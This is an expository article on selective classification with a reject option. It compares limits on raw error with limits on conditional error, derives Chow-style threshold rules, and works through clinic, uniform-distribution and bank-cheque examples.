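# Selective classification: limiting overall error or error among accepted inputs, and the demands of very small error targets

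## What is a classifier that may abstain, and how are its errors counted?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a scan, or one of the ten digits for a handwritten character. An ordinary classifier must label every input, but a selective classifier may abstain, that is, give no label. Engineers have studied selective classifiers since the 1950s, when the task was to read figures printed on cheques, and much of the literature calls the approach classification "with a reject option". *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the usual motive for abstaining. A model that always answers will answer even where it is likely to be wrong, and in medicine or engineering a wrong answer can do serious harm. If the model abstains in those cases, a human expert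 can take them over.

*Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama, 2020) describes a physician who judges from breast ultrasound images whether a mass is benign or malignant and, in more subtle cases, refers the patient to a specialist or recommends a CT scan. A selective classifier in the physician's place would label the clear-cut scans and pass on the rest. It accepts an input when it gives a label and rejects it when it gives none. When it rejects a scan, somebody has to read the scan or pay for a further test.

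El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, write a selective classifier as a pair of functions (f, g), where f labels any input and g determines whether the system releases that label. In many systems, the model computes a confidence score, meant to rank inputs by how likely the label is to be wrong, and g rejects every input whose score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Hendrickx and colleagues describe rejectors that filter inputs before they reach the classifier, rejectors that read the classifier's output, and single models that have "reject" as one more possible output. A filter typically catches only inputs unlike the training data, while a rejector that reads the output can also catch inputs on which the classes overlap. Gangrade and colleagues instead learn one region of inputs for each label, and the system rejects any input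 that falls in none of the regions. They show that a pair (f, g) can be converted into such regions, and back again, without changing any decision, so errors are counted the same way for all these designs.

### Coverage and the error rates

Suppose a clinic runs 10,000 scans through a selective classifier. The classifier accepts 2,000 and passes 8,000 to the specialist. Of the 2,000 labels it gives, 100 are wrong.

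Coverage, written c, is the share of all inputs that the classifier accepts, here 2,000 out of 10,000, or 20%. (In conformal prediction, a neighbouring field, "coverage" instead means the chance that a set of candidate labels contains the true one.) Raw error is the probability that the classifier accepts an input and labels it wrongly, here 100 mistakes out of all 10,000 inputs, or 1%. Conditional error is the probability of a wrong label given that the classifier has accepted the input, here the same 100 mistakes out of the 2,000 accepted inputs, or 5%.

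Class-conditional error is the probability of a wrong label given the true class. Its denominator includes every member of that class, even the rejected ones. If 200 of the 10,000 scans show a malignant mass, and 40 of the 100 wrong labels fall on those scans, the class-conditional error is 40 out of 200, or 20%, for malignant masses and 60 out of 9,800, or about 0.6%, for benign ones. The average of these two rates, weighted by class size, is the raw error of 1%.

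| Quantity | Probability | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, c | P(accepted) | acceptance rate |
| Raw error | P(accepted and wrong) | unconditional error, generalized risk |
| Conditional error | P(wrong, given accepted) | selective risk |
| Class-conditional error | P(accepted and wrong, given true class k) | per-class error |

None of these rates includes the specialist's mistakes. If the specialist misreads some of the 8,000 scans, those mistakes count as the clinic's errors but do not add to the classifier's raw error.

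One identity links raw and conditional error. The probability of two events together is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first, so

raw error = P(accepted) × P(wrong, given accepted) = c × conditional error.

In the clinic, raw error is 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. Because c is at most 1, raw error never exceeds conditional error, and the two are equal only when the classifier accepts everything or makes no mistakes. If the classifier rejects everything, raw error is zero and conditional error is undefined.

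The identity also turns a bound on either error rate into a bound on the other. If conditional error is at most 1%, raw error is also at most 1% at any coverage, but if raw error is at most 1%, conditional error is guaranteed only to be at most 1% divided by c, which is 5% at 20% coverage.

The ratio of conditional to raw error depends only on coverage. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, report a test in which one of them read 10,000 handwritten digits, declined 122 as ambiguous and got 35 of the others wrong. Raw error was 0.350% and conditional error 0.354%, a negligible difference. At a coverage of 20%, conditional error is five times raw error, and at 1% it is a hundred times. Rejecting half of all inputs at random halves raw error but, as Geist and Wilkinson show in their own notation, leaves conditional error unchanged.

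The two error rates apply at different stages of a case. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) considers a patient for whom the system has already accepted its own prediction. That patient's risk of an undetected mistake is the conditional error, 1 in 20 in the clinic above. For a patient who has just arrived, and whose scan may still go to the specialist, the risk of a wrong automatic label is the raw error, 1 in 100. If the system then accepts its prediction for this patient, the conditional error applies instead.

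Conditional error and raw error are both averages of the local error r(x), the probability that the classifier's label for a particular input x is wrong. Conditional error averages r(x) over the accepted inputs, while raw error averages it over all inputs, counting each rejected input as zero.

### Three ways to state the problem

A classifier that rejects every input makes no errors but is useless, so a designer has to specify how much rejection to accept for a given reduction in error. Researchers specify this trade-off in three ways.

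The oldest puts a price on each rejection. It comes from C. K. Chow, whose papers of 1957 and 1970 opened the subject and stand together in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), a volume of reprints. Chow assigns one cost to a wrong label, a lower one to a rejection and the lowest to a correct label. On a scale where a correct label costs 0 and a wrong label costs 1, a rejection costs

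t = (cost of rejection − cost of correct label) / (cost of wrong label − cost of correct label),

and the designer minimises raw error + t × (1 − c). The letter t serves a second time as the rejection threshold on r(x), because under Chow's optimal rule the price and the threshold are the same number. Suppose that a wrong reading costs the clinic $2,000, a specialist's reading $100 and a correct automatic reading nothing. Then t is 0.05. The classifier in the example costs 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.05 per scan on this scale, or $100, which is exactly what the clinic would pay if it sent every scan to the specialist. A selective classifier saves money only when its conditional error is below t.

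The penalties for errors and rejections are often hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control of the car back to its driver. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, add that the two penalties may have different units.

The error-constrained form avoids prices. The designer fixes a target for the error and maximises coverage subject to it. Here the choice of error rate matters a great deal, because the same figure makes two different demands:

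- maximise c, subject to raw error ≤ ε;
- maximise c, subject to conditional error ≤ α.

The clinic's classifier meets a raw target of ε = 1%, but its conditional error is five times the conditional target of α = 1%. Gangrade and colleagues use the raw target, which they find natural and simple, and say that most of their method carries over to conditional or class-conditional limits with minimal changes. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the conditional target.

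In the coverage-constrained form, the designer sets a minimum acceptable coverage and minimises the error. This suits cases where the specialist who handles abstained inputs has limited time. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) motivates this form by noting that nobody can assign a precise penalty to a single abstention, but the rate at which people can process abstained inputs is the bottleneck. Once coverage is fixed, the choice of denominator does not affect which classifier minimises the error, because raw error is conditional error times a constant.

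There is a small disagreement about who first stated the coverage-constrained form. Franc and colleagues wrote that they knew of no formal definition and supplied one in terms of conditional error. But Chow had sought the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate in 1957, and *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* credits him with the solution. Chow used the raw error rate, but at a fixed rejection rate, minimizing raw or conditional error gives the same solution.

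Franc and colleagues proved that all three forms lead to the same kind of rule when both constrained forms use conditional error as the measure. The rule accepts an input x if r(x) is below a threshold, rejects it if r(x) is above the threshold, and, if necessary, decides at random when the two are equal. The forms differ in how the designer arrives at the threshold.

### How conditional error became the usual measure

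Chow measured error and reject rates over all inputs. The 1957 paper, about a machine that reads characters printed in magnetic ink, defines a probability of correct recognition and a probability of rejection, and obtains the error rate by subtracting both from 1. Chow's 1970 paper likewise uses an error rate E, a reject rate R and a correct rate C that add up to 1, with rejected patterns rescanned or inspected manually. It also names the acceptance rate, A = C + E, which is coverage, but does not redefine the error rate as E divided by A. Chow calls a rule optimal if it minimises the reject rate for a given error rate. This is the error-constrained form with a limit on raw error, which Gangrade and colleagues took up fifty years later.

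Conditional error was in use before later theorists wrote about it. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology scored machines for reading handwritten characters in 1992, Geist and Wilkinson defined the error rate as wrong accepted answers divided by all accepted answers. Chow had used the term "error rate" for a different quantity, so anyone comparing figures across these decades has to check the denominator.

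In learning theory, the standard definition of a selective classifier's risk comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener. It is the average loss on the accepted inputs, with coverage in the denominator. They studied the curve of risk against coverage, but the choice of denominator hardly mattered in their central case. There they assumed that one of the candidate classifiers is perfect and asked how much coverage a learner can keep while making no mistakes, so the error rate over all inputs and the error rate among accepted inputs are both zero. The denominator starts to matter when some error is allowed.

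Geifman and El-Yaniv then applied the definition to deep learning. Their procedure takes a trained neural network, a target for the conditional error and a set of labelled examples, and looks for a confidence threshold that meets the target with high probability while keeping coverage high. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they guaranteed a 2% error with probability 99.9% at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. This corresponds to a raw error of about 1.2% over all the photographs, including rejected ones.

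Later authors mostly followed this convention. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022) presents risk "normalized by coverage" as a basic term in the field. On a test sample, this is the ordinary error rate of the accepted examples, which makes it convenient to compute. Traub and colleagues say that evaluations commonly report conditional error at a stated coverage.

Traub and colleagues also brought back raw error, under the name "generalized risk", to compare whole systems. A common summary score averages conditional error over all levels of coverage. They object that this gives too much weight to high-confidence mistakes, which stay in the count as coverage falls while the number of accepted inputs shrinks. They average raw error instead. In their tests of 13 confidence scores on six data sets, this change substantially altered the ranking of the scores on five.

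## Which inputs should it reject, and what does each reduction in error cost?

Suppose the designer knows the local error r(x) of every input. Nobody knows this in practice, but finding the optimal rule under this assumption gives the best trade-off between error and rejection that any rejection rule can reach.

The classifier should give each input its most probable label, because this makes r(x) as small as possible and changing the label of an accepted input does not change coverage. The remaining choice is g(x), the chance that the system accepts x, which can now lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Coverage is E[g] and raw error is E[r g], where E is the average over all inputs.

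### The rule under a limit on raw error

The designer wants to

maximise E[g], subject to E[r g] ≤ ε.

Each accepted input adds the same amount to coverage, but adds to raw error in proportion to its local error. Suppose a rule accepts some inputs with a local error of 20% and rejects others with a local error of 5%. Rejecting 100 of the 20% inputs lowers the expected number of mistakes by 20, so the rule can accept 400 of the 5% inputs instead. Coverage rises by 300 inputs and raw error stays the same. A swap of this kind improves any rule that accepts inputs with a higher local error than some of those it rejects. The best rule therefore accepts inputs in order of local error, lowest first, until raw error reaches the target ε.

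A short proof makes this exact. Let g* accept every input with r(x) < t, reject every input with r(x) > t, and accept inputs with r(x) = t with some fixed probability q, where t and q make the raw error exactly ε. (If raw error stays within ε even at full coverage, the best rule simply accepts everything.) Let g be any other rule that meets the target. At every input,

(g*(x) − g(x)) × (t − r(x)) ≥ 0.

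Where r(x) is below t, g* equals 1 and g cannot exceed it, so neither factor is negative. Where r(x) is above t, g* equals 0 and neither factor is positive. Averaging over all inputs and rearranging gives

t × (E[g*] − E[g]) ≥ E[r g*] − E[r g] ≥ 0,

where the last step holds because g* has a raw error of exactly ε and g has at most ε. Since t is positive, g* has at least as much coverage as g.

The probability q matters only when many inputs tie in local error. Suppose the clinic's 10,000 scans fall into three groups: 2,000 clear ones with a local error of 1%, 3,000 middling ones at 4% and 5,000 murky ones at 20%. A raw target of 1% allows 100 mistakes on average. Accepting the clear scans adds 20. Accepting all the middling scans would add 120, which is too many, so the best rule accepts a random two-thirds of them, adding 80. Coverage is 40%, and t is 4%. If local error varies continuously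 from input to input, ties have probability zero and the rule needs no randomness. Chow's 1957 solution for a fixed rejection rate relied implicitly on such continuity. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* drops the assumption and shows that the best rule randomises only at the threshold.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the best test between two hypotheses. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) apply it to the hypotheses "the label is right" and "the label is wrong". Under the lemma, the system should accept the inputs with the highest ratio of p_c(x) to p_w(x), the densities of x among correctly and wrongly labelled inputs. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is proportional to (1 − r(x)) / r(x), which falls as the local error r(x) rises, so accepting the highest ratios first is the same as accepting the lowest local errors first.

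### The rule under a limit on conditional error

Conditional error is E[r g] / E[g]. Requiring it to be at most α is the same as requiring

E[(r − α) g] ≤ 0.

Accepting an input with local error r(x) below α now raises coverage and creates slack of α − r(x), while accepting one above α uses up r(x) − α of slack. The best rule accepts every input below α, then uses the slack to accept inputs above α, starting with those that have the lowest local error.

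The threshold t lies above the target α because conditional error is an average over the accepted inputs, and an average is lower than its largest value unless all the values are equal. If the designer set t equal to α, the conditional error would normally come out below α, and the classifier would reject inputs that it could accept while still meeting the target. With a conditional target of 2%, the clinic's 2,000 clear scans produce 20 mistakes where the target would allow 40. Each middling scan exceeds the target by two percentage points, so the clinic can accept 1,000 of them before it uses up the 20 spare mistakes. Coverage is then 30% and t is 4%, twice the target. A patient with one of those middling scans faces a local error of 4%, although the clinic meets its 2% limit.

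The earlier proof carries over once t − r is written as (t − α) − (r − α). Averaging the same inequality gives

(t − α) × (E[g*] − E[g]) ≥ E[(r − α) g*] − E[(r − α) g] ≥ 0,

so when t is above α and g* uses up all the slack, no rule that meets the target has more coverage.

The two limits have very different effects when every input's local error is above the target. If every scan had a local error of 2%, the clinic would have to reject all of them to meet a conditional target of 1%, but it could accept half and still meet a raw target of 1%.

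So far every accepted input has counted equally. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, let the value v(x) of an accepted input vary, as when a drug company would rather pursue a novel compound than a familiar one. With a limit on raw error, it is best to accept inputs in order of r(x)/v(x), the error per unit of value, lowest first. With a limit on conditional error, the best order is by (r(x) − α)/v(x), the excess error per unit of value. These orders can differ. Suppose α = 1%, one input has a local error of 2% and a value of 1, and another has a local error of 6% and a value of 4. The second input ranks first under the raw limit (1.5% per unit of value against 2%), but the first input does under the conditional limit (1% against 1.25%). In Bai and Jin's real data sets, dividing by value seldom seemed to change the ranking much, though it changed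 the final decisions in some of their simulations.

A designer may also limit the conditional errors of two classes separately. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) uses a similar exchange argument to derive a rule that still orders inputs by P(Y=1|x), with one cut-off at each end of the scale.

### The price of avoiding one more mistake

Suppose the designer raises the threshold t slightly. The newly accepted inputs all have a local error of about t, so if they make up a share Δc of all inputs, raw error rises by about t × Δc. On a graph of raw error against coverage, the slope of the best achievable curve at any point is therefore the threshold at that point. Chow (1970) derived this relation in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, using the reject rate instead of coverage, which only reverses the sign of the slope.

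The inverse of the slope gives the number of additional inputs the classifier must reject to avoid one more mistake, which is about 1/t. That is four inputs at a threshold of 25% and a hundred at 1%. The classifier first rejects the inputs it is most likely to get wrong, so each further reduction in raw error lowers coverage more than the last. Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, found the same diminishing returns when they applied Chow's analysis to distinguishing two quantum states.

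Adding up the slopes recovers the whole error rate:

raw error at coverage c = ∫₀ᶜ t(u) du,

where t(u) is the threshold that gives coverage u. As Chow pointed out, one can therefore evaluate the error rate from the reject rates alone. If r(x) is correct, a designer can count how many unlabelled inputs the system rejects at each threshold and work out how many mistakes remain, without checking a single label.

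Conditional error has a different slope. Accepting new inputs with a local error of t raises the average error among accepted inputs by (t − conditional error) / c per unit of coverage, where c is the current coverage.

The slope also explains why Chow's penalty for a rejection equals the threshold. In the cost model, the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and t for a rejection, so accepting x incurs an average penalty of r(x). The designer can minimize the average penalty for each input separately by accepting x when r(x) is below t. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the same pointwise argument for any measure of loss, with the expected loss at x in place of r(x).

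The rule stops being useful when the penalty for rejecting an input is too high or zero. With two classes, the more probable label is wrong at most half the time, so if the penalty for a rejection is more than half the penalty for a mistake, the classifier should never reject. Combes and Ferrie observe that if rejections carry no penalty, rejecting everything is as good as any other policy, so there is no reason to run the classifier.

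### One family of rules for all three problems

Franc and colleagues proved that the cost model and the two constrained forms share one class of optimal strategies, which threshold the expected loss at x. The local error r(x) is the special case in which every mistake has the same loss. Franc and Prusa had earlier proved the equivalence for the cost model and the conditional limit in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, and explicitly related the penalty for a rejection to the error target. The proof above for raw error puts the form used by Gangrade and colleagues in the same family.

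Whoever fixes ε, α or c therefore also fixes t, and so acts as if a rejection were t times as bad as a mistake. A designer with even a rough estimate of the true ratio can check the target by comparing that estimate with t.

The theorem assumes that the designer knows the distribution of inputs and labels and can accept any set of inputs. If the available models can only represent regions of certain shapes, the best available region may not follow a threshold on r(x), and the three problems may no longer have matching solutions. The cost model also has the practical advantage of giving t in advance, whereas the designer has to estimate t from data in the constrained forms.

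### A worked example

Gangrade and colleagues illustrate their raw target with a problem that can be solved by hand. The input X is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and an input x belongs to class 1 of two classes with probability P(Y=1|x) = x. Inputs near 0 almost certainly belong to the other class and inputs near 1 to class 1, while an input at 0.5 is equally likely to belong to either.

The best label is class 1 when x is above 0.5 and the other class when x is below 0.5. The local error is the smaller of x and 1 − x. Its average over all inputs is 1/4. This is the Bayes risk, the lowest error possible for a classifier that must label every input.

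A threshold t, at most 0.5, accepts the inputs below t and those above 1 − t. Then

- coverage is c = 2t;
- raw error is twice the integral of x from 0 to t, which is t²;
- conditional error is t² / 2t = t/2.

Under a raw target ε, t² = ε, so t = √ε and coverage is 2√ε, the figure Gangrade and colleagues give. Under a conditional target α, t/2 = α, so t = 2α and coverage is 4α. The formulas hold for targets up to 1/4, where coverage reaches 100%.

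| Threshold t | Coverage | Raw error | Conditional error | Rejections per further mistake avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 25% | 25% | 2 |
| 25% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% | 4 |
| 10% | 20% | 1% | 5% | 10 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 20 |
| 2% | 4% | 0.04% | 1% | 50 |

Limiting raw error to 1% gives a threshold of 10%, a coverage of 20% and a conditional error of 5%. Limiting conditional error to 1% instead lowers the threshold to 2%, coverage to 4% and raw error to 0.04%. The limit on raw error therefore allows five times as much coverage and 25 times as much raw error as the limit on conditional error.

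On 10,000 inputs, a classifier that answers everything makes 2,500 mistakes. Meeting the raw target of 1% means rejecting 8,000 inputs to avoid 2,400 mistakes, or 3.3 rejections per mistake avoided. Meeting the conditional target of 1% means rejecting another 1,600 inputs to avoid 96 more mistakes, or nearly 17 rejections per mistake avoided. Halving a raw target multiplies coverage by about 0.71, while halving a conditional target multiplies it by 0.5. These rates are specific to this example because they depend on how many inputs have a very small local error.

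The solution for the raw target has the same coverage and error rates as the clinic's original classifier, which saved nothing over sending every scan to the specialist at $100 each. If the clinic's scans followed the uniform example, a raw target of 1% would imply a price of 10%, twice the clinic's real price of 5%. The classifier would therefore accept scans with local errors between 5% and 10%, which the specialist could read more cheaply, and the loss on those scans would exactly cancel the saving on the easier ones. A threshold of 5% would lower the average cost to $95 per scan. The conditional target of 1% would imply a price of 2%, so the classifier would reject too many scans, and the average cost would be $96.80.

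### When a confidence score stands in for the local error

A system can apply the threshold to a confidence score instead of r(x) without harm if the score ranks inputs as the local error does, whatever its numerical values. Franc and colleagues call such a score "proper". A decision at one fixed threshold doesn't even require a full ranking. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a rejection counts as 0.2 of a mistake. The system should then answer whenever one class has a probability above 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A learner can therefore learn which side of the threshold each input falls on without estimating the probabilities.

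A common score is the largest softmax probability, which is the probability a neural network assigns to the label it chose. Heng and Soh prove that this score is optimal if it equals the true chance of a correct label at every x. They prove the same for the gap between the network's two highest raw outputs if, in addition, almost all the remaining probability is on the top two classes. Modern networks are often badly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assign do not match how often they are right, so neither condition is safe to assume. Heng and Soh therefore also propose scores that approximate the ratio of p_c to p_w directly, by comparing how close an input is to training examples the classifier got right and to those it got wrong.

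If the order is wrong, the classifier loses coverage or accuracy. In the uniform example, suppose the score is x itself, so the classifier accepts inputs near 1 but rejects those near 0. At 20% coverage it accepts the inputs above 0.8, whose local errors average 10%. Conditional error is then 10% instead of the 5% achieved with the correct order, and raw error is 2% instead of 1%. The classifier has to cut coverage to 14% to bring raw error back to 1%, and to 2% to bring conditional error down to 1%, which is half the coverage the correct order allows at that conditional error.

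Rabanser and Papernot (2025) call this loss "ranking error" in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*. It is the accuracy the system would gain at the same coverage by accepting the inputs with the lowest local error instead of those with the highest scores. In the example just given, it is five percentage points at 20% coverage.

Recalibrating the score often does not improve selection because it leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. If an engineer passes every score through the same increasing function, the system accepts exactly the same inputs at any given coverage. Histogram binning, which replaces all the scores in a range with one value, can make selection worse because it creates ties. Even a perfectly calibrated score can be useless for deciding which inputs to reject. In the uniform example, a score of 75% for every input is correct on average but gives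 no basis for ranking them, so the system rejects at random and conditional error stays at 25% whatever the coverage.

Rabanser and Papernot tested several remedies on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with three network designs. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, improved calibration but left selective performance largely unchanged. It can reorder inputs slightly because the probabilities also depend on the other classes. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most because it changed which inputs ranked highest.

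They measure performance against an oracle that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. Even perfect knowledge of r(x) would not be enough to match it. In the uniform example, the classifier is right on 75% of all inputs, so the oracle could reach 75% coverage without an error. At that coverage, the best rule based on r(x) has an error of 18.75% among accepted inputs. A large gap to the oracle may therefore come from inherently ambiguous inputs, in which case a better score would not close it.

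Calibration does matter when a designer starts from how bad a rejection is compared with a mistake. If a rejection is 5% as bad, the system should stop accepting inputs where the local error reaches 5%, and the score can identify that point only if it is accurate there. Chow's slope also holds in a weaker form. When the threshold is lowered slightly from a given score, raw error rises by the increase in coverage times the average local error of inputs with that score. A calibrated score gives this average correctly, but inputs with the same score may still differ in difficulty.

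Using a separate threshold for each class can correct some ranking mistakes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes this method after showing that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated class probabilities contain errors. Suppose that in the uniform example the model's estimate of local error is twice the true value for every input below 0.5 and correct for the rest. At a raw error of 1%, a single threshold on these estimates yields 19% coverage. Doubling the threshold for the lower class restores coverage to 20%. This works because the model still ranks inputs correctly within each class, but separate thresholds cannot fix a wrong ranking within a class.

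## Why limit the error over all inputs?

Gangrade and colleagues briefly justify limiting raw error by calling it natural and simple. Simplicity is the better reason. They call raw error natural because limiting it directly controls the standard error metric, but conditional error also equals the ordinary error rate at full coverage. Raw error is simpler because it is a sum over accepted inputs, whereas conditional error is a ratio whose denominator changes whenever the classifier accepts more or fewer inputs. The practical arguments for a raw limit all come from this difference.

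### Counting mistakes

If N inputs arrive in a month, the expected number of wrong automatic labels is N × raw error. With 10,000 scans a month and a raw limit of 1%, the clinic can expect at most 100 wrong labels, whatever share of the scans the classifier accepts. A conditional limit of 1% also keeps the expected number to at most 100, but the limit is lower when the classifier accepts fewer scans. It is 20 if the classifier accepts 2,000 scans and 80 if it accepts 8,000. A clinic budgeting for repeat examinations or compensation therefore gets a tighter estimate from a conditional limit only if it knows the coverage.

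Raw error can also be added to other error rates measured over the same inputs. Suppose the specialist misreads 2% of the 8,000 scans that the classifier passes on. Those 160 mistakes are 1.6% of all scans. Adding the classifier's raw error of 1% gives a total of 2.6%, which the clinic can compare with the error rate of a clinic that has no classifier. The classifier's conditional error of 5% must be multiplied by coverage before it can be added.

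In a chain of classifiers, each one receives the inputs that the previous one rejected. If engineers measure each stage's error as a fraction of all the original inputs, the stages' errors add up to the chain's error, so they can divide a total allowance among the stages in advance. Limiting the conditional error, which is the error among accepted inputs, is also convenient here. The chain's conditional error is an average of the stages' conditional errors, weighted by how many inputs each stage accepts. If each stage's conditional error is at most α, the chain's is too, so engineers don't need to divide an allowance.

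The argument from counting requires that mistakes be about equally harmful and that the number of inputs be roughly known. If traffic doubles, the same raw error means twice as many mistakes. Raw error also depends on what counts as an input. If a faulty scanner starts sending blank images and the classifier rejects them all, raw error falls even though the number of mistakes hasn't changed. An operator who limits raw error in order to limit the number of mistakes should also track that number directly.

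### An early case: reading bank cheques

Banks used limits of this kind before most of the theory existed. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a machine that reads the amounts on cheques and sends those it cannot read reliably to human operators. To be economically viable, the bank required the machine to read half the cheques with less than 1% error. The 1% is a raw error, measured over all cheques, because the paper breaks the threshold down as 50% correct, 49% rejected and 1% wrong. The conditional error at that threshold is about 2%, since 1 in every 51 accepted cheques is misread.

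The machine finds the places on the cheque where the amount in figures might be. It cuts each candidate into pieces that might be characters, and a neural network scores every piece against the printable characters. A grammar of well-formed amounts then rules out impossible strings, and the machine picks the best-scoring string that remains. It estimates the probability of this answer given the image and rejects the cheque if the estimate falls below a threshold. This probability is one minus the local error, so the rule has the form Chow had shown to be optimal, provided the estimate is good.

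Of 646 business cheques that the system had categorised as machine-printed, it read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and misread 1%. The previous system read 68% of the same cheques correctly, rejected 31% and misread 1%.

| | Correct | Rejected | Wrong (raw error) | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's viability threshold | 50% | 49% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Previous system | 68% | 31% | 1% | 1.4% |
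| New system | 82% | 17% | 1% | 1.2% |

At these rates, a million cheques would produce about 10,000 misread amounts with either system, but operators would have to read 170,000 cheques instead of 310,000. A raw limit suits the bank well because it has to process every cheque and can add the cost of operators to the cost of correcting misread amounts. The choice of denominator also matters little when coverage is this high, since the error rate is 1% of all cheques and about 1.2% of accepted ones. The test was small, as 1% of 646 cheques is only six or seven mistakes, but the system went into service in several American banks in June 1996 and was reading millions of cheques a day by 1998.

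### What happens when the system rejects more

Rejecting more inputs can never raise raw error, because the mistakes among the inputs still accepted are a subset of the earlier mistakes. This holds for both the underlying probability of error and the error measured on any batch of inputs.

Conditional error can rise even when the classifier makes fewer mistakes. The clinic's best rule under a 2% conditional limit accepts 2,000 clear scans (local error 1%) and 1,000 middling ones (local error 4%). The classifier makes 60 mistakes on these scans, for a raw error of 0.6%. If the hospital then requires a specialist to read all scans of patients under 30, and this removes 1,000 of the clear scans, the classifier makes 50 mistakes on the remaining 2,000. Raw error falls to 0.5%, but conditional error rises to 2.5%, which breaks the 2% limit.

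The example depends on rejections that do not follow the order of local error. If the classifier always rejects the inputs with the highest local error first, conditional error also falls, because the remaining inputs have lower local error on average. The advantage of raw error therefore matters where the confidence score ranks inputs badly or where people, laws or other software can take inputs away from the classifier. A drawback of raw error is that even random rejection brings a system closer to its target.

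A classifier that rejects everything meets every raw target, however small, but its conditional error is undefined because it accepts no inputs. This matters little in theory, because such a classifier still satisfies the rearranged conditional limit, E[(r − α) g] ≤ 0. It causes more trouble in monitoring, because the clinic has no conditional error to report on a day when the classifier accepts no scans, and if it accepts only three, a single mistake produces a rate of 33%.

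### Whether easy inputs pay for mistakes on hard ones

Under a conditional limit, easy accepted inputs create slack for harder ones, whereas under a raw limit no input adds to the allowance.

Suppose the clinic buys a better model that reduces the local error of the clear scans from 1% to 0.1% and changes nothing else. The 2,000 clear scans now cause 2 mistakes instead of 20. With a conditional limit of 2%, the classifier that maximises coverage now accepts 1,900 middling scans instead of 1,000, and makes 76 mistakes on them. That gives 78 mistakes on 3,900 accepted scans, exactly 2%, so the better model produces more wrong labels than the old one, which made 60 mistakes. With a raw limit of 0.6%, the clinic still has 60 mistakes, and the improvement only increases coverage, with 1,450 middling scans accepted.

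A raw limit stops easy inputs from increasing the total number of mistakes, but it does not protect patients with middling scans. Fewer mistakes on clear scans still allow more on middling ones, where they rise from 40 to 58. To prevent that, the clinic would need a limit on r(x) itself or a separate limit for each group.

The additional mistakes under the conditional limit are not necessarily a fault. They come with 900 more automatic labels than the clinic had before, and the error rate among those labels is still the 2% that the clinic had judged acceptable. Someone who has to act on a label may care only about that rate, and a limit on raw error guarantees this person little when coverage is low. The case for limiting raw error is strongest for an institution that handles a known stream of inputs and bears the consequences of all the mistakes in it.

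### One region for each class

The additivity of raw error also underlies one-sided prediction, the method by which Gangrade and colleagues learn their regions. With K classes, call the regions S₁ to S_K, so that the inputs in S_k receive label k. As long as no input lies in two regions, the K kinds of mistake cannot coincide, so

raw error = P(X ∈ S₁, Y ≠ 1) + … + P(X ∈ S_K, Y ≠ K),

where X is the input and Y its true class. Each term is a one-sided error. It covers only the inputs that wrongly receive label k, and it depends on no region except S_k. Coverage is likewise the sum of the probabilities P(X ∈ S_k).

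A designer can therefore split the target ε into allowances ε₁ to ε_K that add up to ε, and look for the largest region for each class that keeps within its allowance. One condition still ties the classes together, since the regions must not overlap and the choice of S₁ restricts the choice of S₂. Gangrade and colleagues identify this condition as the main difficulty of selective classification, and they drop it. What remains is K separate problems:

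maximise P(X ∈ S_k), subject to P(X ∈ S_k, Y ≠ k) ≤ ε_k.

Each of the K problems is a search for the largest region with few false alarms, whereas anomaly detection usually looks for the smallest region that misses few cases. The designer solves the K problems for every way of splitting ε, trims the regions so that each input in an overlap stays in only one of them, and keeps the split that gives the highest coverage. In the theory, an input in an overlap goes to the lowest-numbered class, though any rule would work.

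In the uniform example, where P(Y=1|x) = x, the best region for class 1 contains the inputs above some point. If the region has width w, its one-sided error is w²/2, and by symmetry the same formula holds for the other class. With ε = 1%, an even split allows each region a one-sided error of 0.5% and therefore a width of 10%. Coverage is then 20%, the highest possible, so the search over splits selects the even one. Giving nine tenths of the allowance to one class would make the widths 13.4% and 4.5% and reduce coverage to 17.9%. The two regions lie at opposite ends of the interval and do not touch when ε is below 25%.

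### Why the overlap is small

The separately chosen regions may overlap, but Gangrade and colleagues prove that the overlap has a probability of at most 2ε. Each input has only one true class, so an input that lies in two regions is a mistake for at least one of them, and the allowances limit the probability of such mistakes.

The proof adds up, over all classes k, the probability that X lies in S_k and also in some other region. For each k, there are two cases:

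- If the true class is not k, X is a one-sided error of S_k. The probability of this case is at most P(X ∈ S_k, Y ≠ k).
- If the true class is k, X is a one-sided error of whichever other region S_j it lies in. The probability of this case is at most the sum of P(X ∈ S_j, Y = k) over all j other than k.

The probabilities in the first case sum over k to at most ε, because the allowances add up to ε. The sum for the second case contains the same one-sided errors, grouped by true class instead of by region, so it is also at most ε, and the total is at most 2ε.

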